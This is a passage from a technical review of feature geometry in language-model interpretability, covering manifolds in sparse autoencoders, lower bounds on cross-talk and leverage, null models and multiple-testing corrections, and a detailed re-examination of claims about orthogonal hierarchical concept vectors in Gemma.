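Bhalla and colleagues produced these cases with artificial data. They placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and added together points from four shapes at a time. They then trained SAEs that could use between 3 and 25 entries per input. The SAEs were best at capturing shapes compactly when the number of active entries was within a limited range. They split the shapes among entries shared with other shapes when the number was below that range, and used many redundant entries for each shape when it was above.

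Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution in its activations for quantities such as age, temperature and year. Adding entries kept improving the reconstruction of each shape, well beyond the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. On the temperature curve, one entry responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. On the curve for years, some entries responded to the decade and others to the final digit, so the latter were active every ten years. The region covered by one entry can therefore consist of separate parts of the timeline.

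Different SAEs also divided the same shape differently. Their decoder directions matched only weakly, but their activations on a given manifold matched well. Exact cosines between decoder directions may therefore depend on the SAE, while the shape the directions describe is a property of the model.

Results conflict on whether cosines can identify the entries that belong to one shape. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping decoder directions by cosine. Bhalla and colleagues took three entries each for colours, weekdays and temperature, and found that cosines did not separate the three groups. Two measures based on which entries are active together worked better. One was the probability that an entry is active when another is, and the other was the strength of the direct link between two entries in an Ising model, a statistical model in which a link can also mean that one entry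 tends to be inactive when the other is active.

But a test with nine entries is small, and it may understate how well cosines work. Three directions spread evenly around a circle have pairwise cosines of −0.5, while a fuller set would include neighbours with high cosines. The two findings are compatible if cosines can be used to follow a chain of neighbouring entries, but not a chain with gaps.

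Bhalla and colleagues also used the Ising model to search for shapes without using labels. It recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But they describe the method as unreliable because many entries respond to several things.

### Scaling and the number of features found

Dividing a manifold into ever smaller regions could also use up entries that an SAE needs for other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as choosing how many entries to give each feature. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). If every feature is a single direction, the best SAE gives one entry to each feature, starting with the most common, so doubling the number of entries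 doubles the number of features it finds.

On a manifold, each extra entry may reduce the error a little further. Michaud and colleagues assume that the error for a feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β. An SAE with N entries should then keep adding entries to a common feature until one more would do as much good elsewhere. If β is smaller than α, the number of features it finds grows only as

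N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many entries finds only about five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

The paper leaves open whether real SAEs behave this way. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the measured β was about 0.05, and adding entries kept reducing the error up to at least 10,000 entries. When the distance from the centre also varied, the improvement stopped after about two entries per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Real features also vary in strength, like the cone-shaped weekday feature in GPT-2, and Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest reason to doubt that real SAEs have this problem. But the dilution in Llama shows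 that real SAEs often use more entries than a minimal set of axes would need.

The value of α is just as uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly activation frequencies fall from common to rare entries in SAEs for Gemma 2, and suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and the slope in their formula is −(1+α), which would make α negative. In that case the problem would not arise. Both estimates rely on each feature having one entry, which would not be true if SAEs were dividing up manifolds.

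Decoder cosines are a further check on whether SAEs divide shapes finely, because many entries on a small shape must have close neighbours. In the Gemma 2 SAEs, nearest neighbours were closer than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 entries with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In the SAE the researchers examined, those neighbours were never active. This is evidence that the SAEs don't divide circles very finely, since about 26 evenly spaced entries would bring neighbouring cosines to 0.97. It is weaker evidence about higher-dimensional surfaces, which have room for many more entries before any two come that close.

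### Local maps of a curve

A defender of sparse dictionaries can accept that the shapes are curved and still describe them with directions. Suppose an SAE has 12 directions evenly spaced around a circle. Every point on the circle is exactly a weighted sum of two neighbouring directions, with no negative weights. If only one direction can be active, the error is at most 26% of the radius. Each direction therefore describes part of the circle. Goodfire also considers SAEs useful for breaking down activations, despite their limitations.

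This description leaves out which entries belong together and how they connect, which matters when a researcher tries to change what the model represents. Suppose an activation is at Monday on a circle of radius 1, and the researcher adds the direction for Thursday at the same strength. The two vectors nearly cancel because their cosine is −0.90. Their sum points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and has a length of 0.45. To reach Thursday, the researcher must also remove the Monday component or move the activation along the circle.

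Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that curved shapes are compatible with a fixed set of basic features, each with its own direction. They studied an SAE with 131,072 entries, trained on a Google model that turns texts into vectors. They selected 12 entries related to months and recorded how active each was on the 366 dates of a leap year. PCA of these activation strengths, without the decoder directions, revealed a curved structure like the one in the model's own vectors. Eight colour-related entries gave a similar result for 374 colours. Because the researchers chose the entries by inspection, the examples show that this kind of reconstruction is possible but don't establish that it works for every manifold.

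They also found that about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in each of five larger SAEs. If most features were regions of manifolds, the larger SAEs should have split many of them into smaller regions. The result suggests that many common features are stable units, at least in the two text-embedding models they studied, though it doesn't rule out manifolds among the rest.

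A ring in a plot of activations is not evidence that the feature directions overlap, and checking for overlap requires the directions' Gram matrix. Suppose the 12 month entries had orthogonal directions, and dates near the end of a month activated both that month's entry and the next one. The activations would still follow a closed curve through the year, but the curve would extend through 12 dimensions. Overlapping directions could fit a similar loop into as few as two dimensions.

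## How much overlap an unstructured code has

Crowding and chance make feature directions overlap even when their arrangement means nothing. Any claim about a cycle, hierarchy or cluster therefore needs a comparison with an arrangement that lacks it. The minimum average overlap can be calculated exactly from the number of directions and the number of dimensions. The rest of the comparison depends on the choice of null model, and many patterns differ clearly from one null model but not from another.

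### The lower bound on cross-talk

A code is a set of F feature directions of length 1 in d dimensions, where F is greater than d. The directions are the columns φ₁, φ₂, … of a matrix Φ. The cross-talk from feature j to feature i is the inner product ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩, which is the interference j causes in i when j is active at strength 1.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) derives a lower bound on cross-talk from the Gram matrix G = ΦᵀΦ. The F diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to F. Its rank is at most d, so at most d eigenvalues are above zero. The squares of the entries have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues, and this sum is smallest when d equal eigenvalues share the total. Each eigenvalue is then F/d, and their squares add up to F²/d. Subtracting the diagonal leaves F²/d − F = F(F − d)/d for the F(F − 1) ordered pairs of different features. The mean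 squared cross-talk is therefore at least

W = (F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

This is the Welch bound, which appears in the packing section as a total over all pairs. For 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions, W is about 0.00046. Its square root is 0.0214, only 3% below the root-mean-square cosine of random directions.

A network may read a feature with a different vector from the one it uses to write it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the same bound holds for every linear readout, provided each readout returns 1 for its own feature at strength 1. Without this condition, shrinking the readout vectors would seem to remove the cross-talk. For three directions at 120 degrees, W is 1/4, so the largest cross-talk must be at least 1/2. Dividing one readout vector by 10 and the other two by 20 lowers the largest cross-talk to 1/20, but it also weakens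 the signal from each feature. Rescaling the readouts so that each signal is 1 again brings the largest cross-talk back to 1/2.

The average also constrains individual pairs only loosely. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that the share of pairs with an absolute cosine of at least τ cannot exceed the mean squared cosine divided by τ². In a code at the bound with 16 directions per dimension, each direction can have up to 15/τ² such partners on average, or 60 when τ is 0.5. A dictionary could therefore contain many clusters of similar directions and still have the lowest possible average.

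Borobia and colleagues give an extreme case, a code made of several copies of one set of perpendicular directions. With 16 copies in 2,048 dimensions, each direction has 15 exact duplicates and is perpendicular to all the others. The mean squared cross-talk is 15/32,767, exactly W, even though no readout could tell the duplicates apart.

### Leverage

High cross-talk can come from the code or from a poor choice of readout. To separate the two, Borobia and colleagues calculate the least cross-talk that any linear readout of a given code can achieve. Let S = ΦΦᵀ and suppose the directions span the space. A readout vector g with g·φᵢ = 1 has a total squared response of gᵀSg to all the features, and 1 of that comes from feature i itself. The smallest possible remainder is

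1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ = φᵢᵀS⁻¹φᵢ.

hᵢ is the leverage of feature i. A leverage of 1 means some readout detects the feature without any cross-talk. A low leverage means the other directions can add up to φᵢ with small coefficients, so the feature is hard to isolate. The leverages always add up to d, so their average is d/F. Leverage is closely related to Dᵢ, the fraction of a dimension that Elhage and colleagues measured in the toy model. For directions of length 1, Dᵢ describes the cross-talk when the readout is the feature's own direction, while leverage describes the cross-talk with the best possible readout.

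Dividing the best achievable mean squared cross-talk by W gives the ratio

R = d / (F(F − d)) · (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … − F).

R measures how evenly the features share the dimensions. It is 1 exactly when every feature has leverage d/F, and it is larger when leverage is uneven.

For three directions in the plane at 120 degrees to each other, S is 3/2 times the identity matrix, so each leverage is 2/3 and each reciprocal is 3/2. R is then 2/3 · (4.5 − 3) = 1. If the three directions are instead two orthogonal directions and a copy of one of them, the two identical directions have leverage 1/2 and the other has leverage 1. The reciprocals add up to 5, so R is 2/3 · (5 − 3) = 4/3.

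Duplicating the other direction as well gives four features with leverage 1/2, and R falls back to 1. But the code is worse in one respect, because no readout can distinguish any feature from its copy.

### Random codes and released dictionaries

Random codes reach the bound almost exactly. Borobia and colleagues generated seven of them, with between 4.5 and 85.3 directions per dimension, and R was between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Random directions all have nearly the same leverage, so they share the dimensions evenly without any training. Closeness to the bound is therefore no evidence that a trained code has learned an efficient arrangement.

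A comparison between a trained code and a random one has to use the same kind of readout for both. When Borobia and colleagues read 2,048 random directions in 128 dimensions with the directions themselves, the cross-talk was 1.066 times the bound. With two directions per dimension, it was about twice the bound. A researcher who compared these figures with the cross-talk from the best readout of a trained code could mistake a difference between readouts for an effect of learning.

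Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 released matrices, which they call dictionaries. Of these, 24 were SAE decoders for Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 language models. The other 16 came from the language model LFM2.5-350M and contained the directions that its neurons write to. All 40 had a higher R than a random code of the same shape, with values from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The differences are modest. Even the highest value, from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, corresponds to an increase of only about 10% in root-mean-square cross-talk.

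The dictionaries did worse than random codes, which suggests that training did not only minimise average cross-talk. W counts every pair of features equally, whereas the toy model gives more room to frequent or important features. Uneven leverage could reflect such priorities or clusters of related features crowded into the same few dimensions. R does not distinguish between these explanations or show which features overlap.

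SAE training might also produce uneven leverage on any input. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used two SAE collections from the research group EleutherAI, trained with the same recipe and text, one on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a randomly initialised copy. R was higher for the trained model in all ten layers, ranging from 1.0105 to 1.1351, compared with 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the random copy.

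Most of the excess therefore seems to depend on what the model learned. However, the SAEs for the random copy were still slightly above the bound, while random directions of the same shape gave 1.0001. If the effects of the SAE and the model add, the SAE accounts for over 40% of the excess at layer 3 but under 5% at layer 18. The lowest of the 40 values, 1.0055 for layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B, also falls within the range for the random copy of SmolLM2.

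Borobia and colleagues note several limits. The conclusion about learning rests on a single pair of models, and each random control is a single draw, although leverages in large random codes vary very little. Some SAE entries may never activate on real text, but their directions still change the leverage of the others, so two SAEs that compute the same thing can have different values of R. This problem is probably greatest in wide dictionaries, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that R barely changed between 4,084 and 65,536 entries for Pythia-160M.

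It is also unclear whether the excess matters in practice. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before leverage alone guarantees that at least one feature can't be reliably detected by any linear readout with a threshold. All 40 dictionaries reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than their random controls. This is a worst case for one feature, and it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same leverages as R. The paper does not test whether the excess affects either reconstruction or attempts to change a model's output.

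### What each null model rules out

R summarises a whole code, but most claims about feature geometry concern a particular pattern. To test such a claim, a researcher compares the observed pattern with null models that remove some kinds of structure and keep others. The table lists common null models, roughly from least to most strict.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a pattern that beats it rules out |
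|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | The number of directions and dimensions | Crowding in a space whose dimensions are all used equally |
| Shuffled labels | Every vector and every cosine | A match that other assignments of the names would fit as well |
| Shuffled coordinates | The length and values of each vector | An effect of the sizes of the individual numbers |
| Rewired graph | How many neighbours each vector has | An effect of some vectors having many neighbours |
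| Untrained network | The architecture, the input data and the method of analysis | A pattern that these produce without learning |

The order is only approximate because the null models test different claims. Shuffling labels, for example, can test whether directions on a circle follow calendar order, but not whether they overlap more than chance would predict. The chance of an accidental match is 1 in 360 for the seven weekdays and about 1 in 20 million for the 12 months.

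Random vectors are a weak comparison if a network uses its dimensions unequally. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws random directions with the same covariance as the network's activations, so that directions with more variance appear more often, to test whether any typical direction would have the measured effect. It also shuffles the labels and repeats the fit, to test whether the fitting procedure can produce the effect from meaningless labels. Shuffling only after the fit would not test this. The WordNet hierarchies need both controls, because the researchers whitened the word vectors and fitted the concept vectors to labelled words.

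Shuffling each vector's coordinates in its own random order preserves the vector's length but removes any component it shares with other vectors. A large number in the same coordinate of every vector would then be enough to beat the null model, even if it had nothing to do with meaning. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) instead uses a different reordering for each experimental condition and applies it to all of that condition's vectors. This keeps the arrangement within each condition and breaks only the directions that several conditions share, which are the directions the paper tests.

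Graph rewiring links each vector to its nearest neighbours, then swaps links at random without changing how many links each vector has. If a few vectors are neighbours of many others, they can make unrelated vectors look like a cluster, and the rewired graph keeps this effect.

Untrained networks also come in several versions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models at their starting weights, and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the rest. It is especially useful for feature geometry because it can show whether a pattern in a later layer simply comes from the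 word vectors.

In many settings, language models could explain the SAE features of the randomised networks about as well as those of the trained ones. The explanation scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random vector. Unlike those of the trained networks, the features of the randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, even in late layers. Trained and random networks can therefore have similar scores on an ordinary interpretability test even when another measurement distinguishes them, as R did for SmolLM2.

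Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Some versions fixed the decoder directions at random vectors, and others required them to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with random vectors. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, so good explanations of individual features are not evidence that their directions are arranged meaningfully. The 0.8 restriction is not a null model for geometry, because two directions that each have a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated random vectors can still share a component that gives them a cosine of 0.36 with each other. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, that is about 17 standard deviations above zero.

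An untrained network can also have structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares trained vision models with random noise, image pixels and untrained networks. Different untrained networks shared some structure because they processed the same images, but this structure differed strongly from what the trained models shared. A pattern that is stronger in a trained network than in an untrained one depends on training, but it could still come from correlations in the data. Comparing with an untrained network also cannot show whether a second training run would produce the same pattern.

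### Gene models and 141 hypotheses

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the null model. The study examined scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in individual cells. Its vectors represent genes, not SAE features, so it is relevant here for how its tests behaved.

An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds. They covered loops, communities, curved distances and other patterns, and many of the tests measured whether a pattern helped identify pairs of genes in which one regulates the other. About 70 gave clearly negative results and 30 were inconclusive. The other 40 or so had results in the expected direction, but only about 27 beat their main null model and fewer than 15 passed the strictest test.

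Loops are the clearest example. The study measured them with persistent homology, which links points within a growing distance of each other and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in. In lung tissue, 11 of scGPT's 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than vectors with shuffled coordinates, and all 12 did in two other datasets. But none of the 24 tests against rewired graphs was significant.

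Rewiring changes which genes are neighbours, so the result suggests that graphs with different neighbours have just as much loop structure. This counts against Kendiukhov's conclusion that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours. Random links can also create many loops by connecting distant parts of a graph. The failure therefore shows that the amount of looping is not distinctive, but not that the genes are arranged randomly.

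At least 15 hypotheses had large effects that disappeared under stricter controls. One measure of curvature improved the identification of regulatory pairs in all 24 tests, with an average gain of 0.079 in AUROC, the probability of ranking a true pair above a false one. But it did not beat its null model in any of the six combinations of tissue and data split. In another series of experiments, adding more biological annotations raised the gain from 0.094 to 0.134, but all combinations beat the null model before the addition and none did after it. A larger effect can therefore be weaker evidence if the null model also produces a large effect.

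Another null model matched gene pairs by how strongly their activity was correlated. Genes that are active together tend to have nearby vectors whether or not one regulates the other. With this control, the gain from one measure of distance fell from 0.017 to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets. The equivalent control for language would compare related words with unrelated words that appear together equally often.

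In the strictest test, a result had to exceed the 95th percentile of every null model. In a final audit, results passed in only three of nine groups of tests, and the average margin was positive only for immune tissue. None of the listed null models was an untrained network, so the input data could still explain some of the surviving results. Kendiukhov's strongest evidence that the geometry reflects biology is that scGPT and Geneformer arrange genes similarly, with an average correlation of 0.80 after alignment. But untrained vision models also share some structure when they process the same images, so this comparison needs an untrained control too.

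### Searching for many shapes

A researcher who looks for circles, trees and clusters in every layer will eventually find one by chance. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and that 100 tests have a chance of over 99%. With 141 tests, a researcher would expect about seven false positives even if every hypothesis were false.

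Kendiukhov's 27 results are well above seven, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all of them. But the calculation is only rough, because many hypotheses had to pass several tests and the hypotheses were not independent. The AI system built later hypotheses on earlier successes, and from about the 70th onwards it judged nearly all of them by how much they improved on the same measure.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the threshold for 141 tests is about 0.00035. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/141, and counts the k smallest as significant. When k is 27, that limit is about 0.0096.

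Such small p-values require many null comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on many randomised networks and counting how often the result is at least as strong as the real one. The p-value is this count plus 1, divided by the number of randomised networks plus 1. With 20 null comparisons, it cannot be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would need at least 239 comparisons. Kendiukhov used 20 shuffles for each test of loops, so the smaller p-values in that study presumably rely on pooled shuffles or an assumed distribution.

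A single random draw shows what a null model can look like but not how much it varies, and using several kinds of control does not remove this limit. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, studied how activations change from layer to layer in three language models. They used random labels, untrained models, shuffled layers and several kinds of plot, and they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. But they shuffled the labels with one fixed random seed and also used a single seed for the untrained models.

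Corrections also don't account for tests left out of the count. A researcher may try several measures, cutoffs and sets of features, then report only the combination with the clearest shape. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends choosing the measures and cutoffs in advance and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

When a search covers many groups of features, the chance of finding a match depends on how many possible results would count as one. If 1,000 groups each contained seven items with a natural cyclic order, about three would match that order by chance. Few groups of words have such an order, so a circle of weekdays in calendar order is stronger evidence than it would be in that case. Far more results would count as a match if the target were vaguer, such as any recognisable ring.

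The best of many scores is higher by chance than a typical one, just as the largest cosine in a random dictionary is. A direct remedy is to repeat the whole search on each null dataset, record the best score from each, and compare the best real score with those. Kendiukhov's strictest test takes a maximum over null models instead of over hypotheses, so it protects against choosing a weak null model but not against trying 141 patterns and reporting the best.

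## Whether hierarchical geometry survives random and shuffled controls

Park and colleagues measured cosines close to zero between a concept such as "animal" and the refinement that turns it into "mammal". Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (December 2024) that the same method finds such right angles, and simplices too, in almost any set of word lists. They presented the work in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, and they call both results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" in the conference abstract.

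### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code, with the same settings, on two new sets of words from ChatGPT. One had six groups of emotion words, such as "mirth" and "bliss" under joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" under sadness. The other had five nonsense groups of about 100 words each, with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" in the same group. They also repeated the animal experiment with a random, untrained matrix in place of Gemma's word vectors. The plots showed much the same right angles and simplices as the originals.

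The emotion words are a poor negative control, because joy and sadness are both kinds of emotion and the theory predicts orthogonal refinements for them too. Golechha and colleagues also included them because they expected joy words, as the opposite of sadness words, to have negative readings along the sadness direction. The readings were instead scattered around zero. The researchers argue that such a space is bad for steering, because moving a model away from sadness would not move it towards joy.

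Kiho Park, first author of the original paper, answered this in a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier, shorter version of the critique. The plot contained no estimate of the joy vector. When Park estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten standard deviations above the zero expected for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. The two concepts are therefore not orthogonal, but their overlap is positive, whereas the critics expected a negative one. The hierarchical view predicts a positive overlap because both vectors should contain the "emotion" vector.

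A reader of the longer critique noticed a more basic problem with plots of this kind. The mammal words help determine both the mammal axis and the animal axis, and the first nonsense group helps determine both its own axis and the axis for all the nonsense words. Words that help define both axes tend to have positive values on both, whatever they mean.

Suppose a concept vector is the average of N unrelated word vectors of equal length in d dimensions, and every reading is divided by the concept vector's squared length. The N words then have an average reading of exactly 1, while other words scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about √(N/d). For 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so a plot would show two separate clouds even for a meaningless category.

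### Six tokens and two invented categories

Golechha and colleagues explain the orthogonality with an example vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a six-dimensional space. They invent two categories, "blegg" for a, b and c, and "rube" for d, e and f. They divide the bleggs into "lant" (a), "nant" (b) and "blip" (c). They argue that whitening makes the six token vectors orthogonal whatever the model has learned, and we can treat each vector as having length 1.

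The post defines the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c, which does not satisfy the theorem. Since the lant vector is a, the inner product of blegg with lant minus blegg is 1 − 3 = −2, when it should be 0. Park and colleagues' definition requires the average, because it makes the length of a concept vector equal to its words' reading along that direction. With blegg = (a + b + c)/3,

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

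The contrast between lant and nant is also orthogonal to blegg and to the contrast between blegg and rube, so the slip does not undermine the argument. Because the equations would hold equally well if a, d and f were the bleggs, they provide no evidence about what the model has learned.

The example ignores that whitening also subtracts the mean. Six vectors that add up to zero cannot all be perpendicular to each other, and after whitening their pairwise cosines are −1/5. The averages still satisfy the theorem, because it is enough for every blegg token to have the same inner product with the blegg vector.

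### A vocabulary larger than the space

Gemma's 256,000 token vectors cannot all be orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the equations should hold even for invented categories, with errors of around 0.022 (1/√2048).

Whitening makes randomly chosen words nearly orthogonal on average. It gives the vocabulary equal variance in every direction, so the root-mean-square inner product of two randomly chosen words must be √2048, while their average squared length is 2048. If the words have similar lengths, their root-mean-square cosine is 0.022, the same as for random directions. But this is an average over about 33 billion pairs, so related words can still overlap strongly.

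High dimensionality alone also cannot explain the measured right angles. The theorem concerns the angle between a parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's, so the parent's vector contributes to both. If the two concepts were unrelated and their vectors had equal lengths, the cosine would be −0.71, not 0. The invented categories satisfy the theorem because lants are a subset of bleggs, so their word lists are nested.

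### Points outside a polytope

For the simplices, Golechha and colleagues ask how likely a random vector is to fall inside the convex hull of k concept vectors. If k is smaller than the number of dimensions, the hull has no volume in the full space, just as a flat triangle has no volume in a room, so the probability is zero in exact arithmetic and tiny on a computer. When there are more vectors than dimensions, they cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi, which implies that a random vector in 2,048 dimensions would usually fall outside the hull unless there were more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ concepts.

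This explains why one concept's polytope rarely contains another concept. The original claim, that the alternatives under "animal" form a simplex, is just as easy to satisfy, because n + 1 or fewer random vectors in an n-dimensional space almost always form a simplex.

In a comment on the earlier post, Park appeals to a stronger prediction, that the words of each category should gather at its corner of the simplex. In the published plot, the words are somewhat spread out around the corners. Even this clustering results partly from the method, because Park and colleagues plotted the same words they used to fit the vectors.

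The size of a simplex may be more informative than its shape. One reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* worried that its ChatGPT-generated nonsense lists were not random enough, and drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. These tokens also formed simplices, but lay closer to the centre than the animal words did. We should expect this if the animal words share a component, because averaging preserves a shared component and shrinks unrelated ones.

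### Shuffled vectors

The third version of Park and colleagues' paper, from February 2025, contains several controls for these problems. Park and colleagues added them in response to the earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and not to the December critique. The post was online by 28 September 2024, and the second version of the paper followed on 9 October. Kiho Park commented on the post that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines and that the second version added them in response. The December critique repeats the post's argument without discussing the new controls.

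The main control gives each word the vector of another word chosen at random, but keeps WordNet's lists. "Mammal" might then contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and "animal" might contain those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

| Measurement | Gemma's vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of held-out words along their concept vector, where theory predicts 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
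| Cosine between siblings | Substantial | Close to 0 |
| Cosine between parent and child | Substantial | Still visible |
| Cosine between parent and refinement, using all words | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| The same cosine, using separate 70% samples of words | Close to 0 | About −0.2 |

When the researchers used all the words, the shuffled vectors passed the orthogonality test too. This confirms the central point of the critique, and Park and colleagues explain it in an appendix. Treat the shuffled word vectors as perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each concept vector as the average of its words. If the parent has P words, each of them has an inner product of 1/P with the parent vector. The average of any subset must have the same inner product, and so does the parent with itself. Therefore

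parent · (child − parent) = 1/P − 1/P = 0.

These assumptions also reproduce other predictions of the theory. If the parent has P words and the child has C, the cosine between their vectors is √(C/P), or 0.71 when the parent has twice as many words. This is why the overlap between parent and child survives the shuffle. The squared lengths of the parent and child vectors are 1/P and 1/C, so narrower concepts have longer vectors simply because they average over fewer words.

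Part of the result is automatic even for real word vectors, which are not perpendicular. If a parent's children divide up all its words without overlapping, the parent's average is the average of its children's averages, weighted by number of words. The inner products between the parent and the refinements must therefore average to zero under the same weighting, so only their spread around zero can count as evidence. Discriminant analysis reduces this spread because it favours directions along which all the parent's words have similar values.

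### Separate samples of words

To break the nesting, Park and colleagues fitted each concept vector to its own random 70% of the words, so about 30% of the words used to fit a child's vector were not used to fit its parent's. The shuffled cosines became clearly negative, but Gemma's stayed close to zero. Park and colleagues call a cosine of −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions, and conclude that the orthogonality in Gemma reflects meaning.

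A calculation that appears in neither paper shows where a value like −0.2 could come from. With perpendicular word vectors, the parent's average now covers 0.7P words, so its squared length is 1/(0.7P). About 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample and have an inner product of 1/(0.7P) with the parent vector, while the rest have an inner product of 0. The child's inner product with the parent is therefore about 1/P, which is too small to cancel the parent's squared length. Dividing the difference by the lengths of the two vectors gives an expected cosine of about

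−0.3 / √(r − 0.4), where r = P/C.

The expected cosine for random vectors is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, −0.14 when it has five times as many and −0.10 when it has ten times as many. A cosine of −0.2 is therefore about what random vectors should give when the parent has two or three times as many words as the child. It would be surprising if the two directions were independent, but both are computed from the parent vector.

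The same reasoning explains most of Gemma's result. Let h be the average reading of words that the parent's sample left out, on a scale where words in the sample average 1. If the child's words are typical of the parent's, the child vector has a reading of about 0.7 + 0.3h. The cosine is then proportional to

−0.3(1 − h).

For shuffled vectors, h is 0. For Gemma's vectors, the test on held-out words shows that h is close to 1, so the cosine must be close to 0. Using separate samples therefore mostly repeats the held-out test, giving evidence that the words for a concept share a component but adding little evidence for a right angle.

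The small cosines in Gemma add some information, because the words under a child concept need not be typical of the parent concept. If mammal words had much higher readings along the "animal" direction than other animal words, the cosine for "mammal" would be positive. The small cosines therefore rule out large differences of this kind along the fitted directions, though the discriminant analysis used to fit them tends to produce directions without such differences.

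Park and colleagues found the same pattern for successive refinements, such as the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "dog". For these refinements, the calculation gives −0.27 for shuffled vectors when each list is half as long as the one above it.

### Random parents

In another control, Park and colleagues kept Gemma's vectors but replaced the parent with a randomly selected concept. The cosine was far from zero, which they take to show that high dimensionality alone does not explain the orthogonality.

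The interpretation depends on where the random concept goes. According to the paper's description, it replaces the parent in both places, so the test subtracts it from the child and then compares the difference with it. For a concept w and an unrelated concept r whose vectors have the same length, the inner product of w − r with r is −‖r‖², and w − r has length √2·‖r‖. Therefore

cos(w − r, r) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

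Subtracting the true parent and using the random concept only for the comparison would have given an expected cosine close to zero. The reported values are far from zero, which fits the paper's description.

Park's figures for the emotion words show the same effect. The cosine between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, close to the 0.71 expected for unrelated vectors of equal length. The sign is positive because joy is subtracted from sadness, rather than the reverse.

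This control therefore refutes a crude version of the critique, that any concept is orthogonal to any refinement in a large enough space. But unrelated vectors also give a cosine far from zero in an untrained model, so the control does not show that training produces the right angles. It also does not test the effect of nested word lists, because a randomly selected concept's list will usually not contain the child's words.

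A better comparison would build an invented parent from the mammal words and enough unrelated nouns to match the length of the "animal" list. If mammal words share a strong component that the added nouns lack, they should have higher readings along the average of the whole list, and the cosine between this parent and the refinement should be positive. A cosine near zero for the real parent would then mean that "animal" groups mammals with words that share that component. Neither paper reports this comparison. A researcher should also run the test with simple averages, because discriminant analysis tries to equalise the readings.

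### Held-out words and siblings

The held-out test distinguishes Gemma's vectors from shuffled ones without relying on nested lists. If Gemma's vectors for mammal words had no component in common, the held-out words would have readings near zero, as they did after shuffling. Their readings were close to 1, which is evidence that the vectors share a component.

But the lists contain several forms of the same word, which makes the test easier to pass. A random split can put "dog" among the fitted words and "Dogs" among the held-out ones. If every word had four forms, a held-out form would have a 97% chance of having at least one other form among the fitted words. Suppose forms of the same word had a cosine of 0.5 with one another and different words were unrelated. If the concept vector were a simple average, held-out words from a nonsense category would then have a reading of about 0.5.

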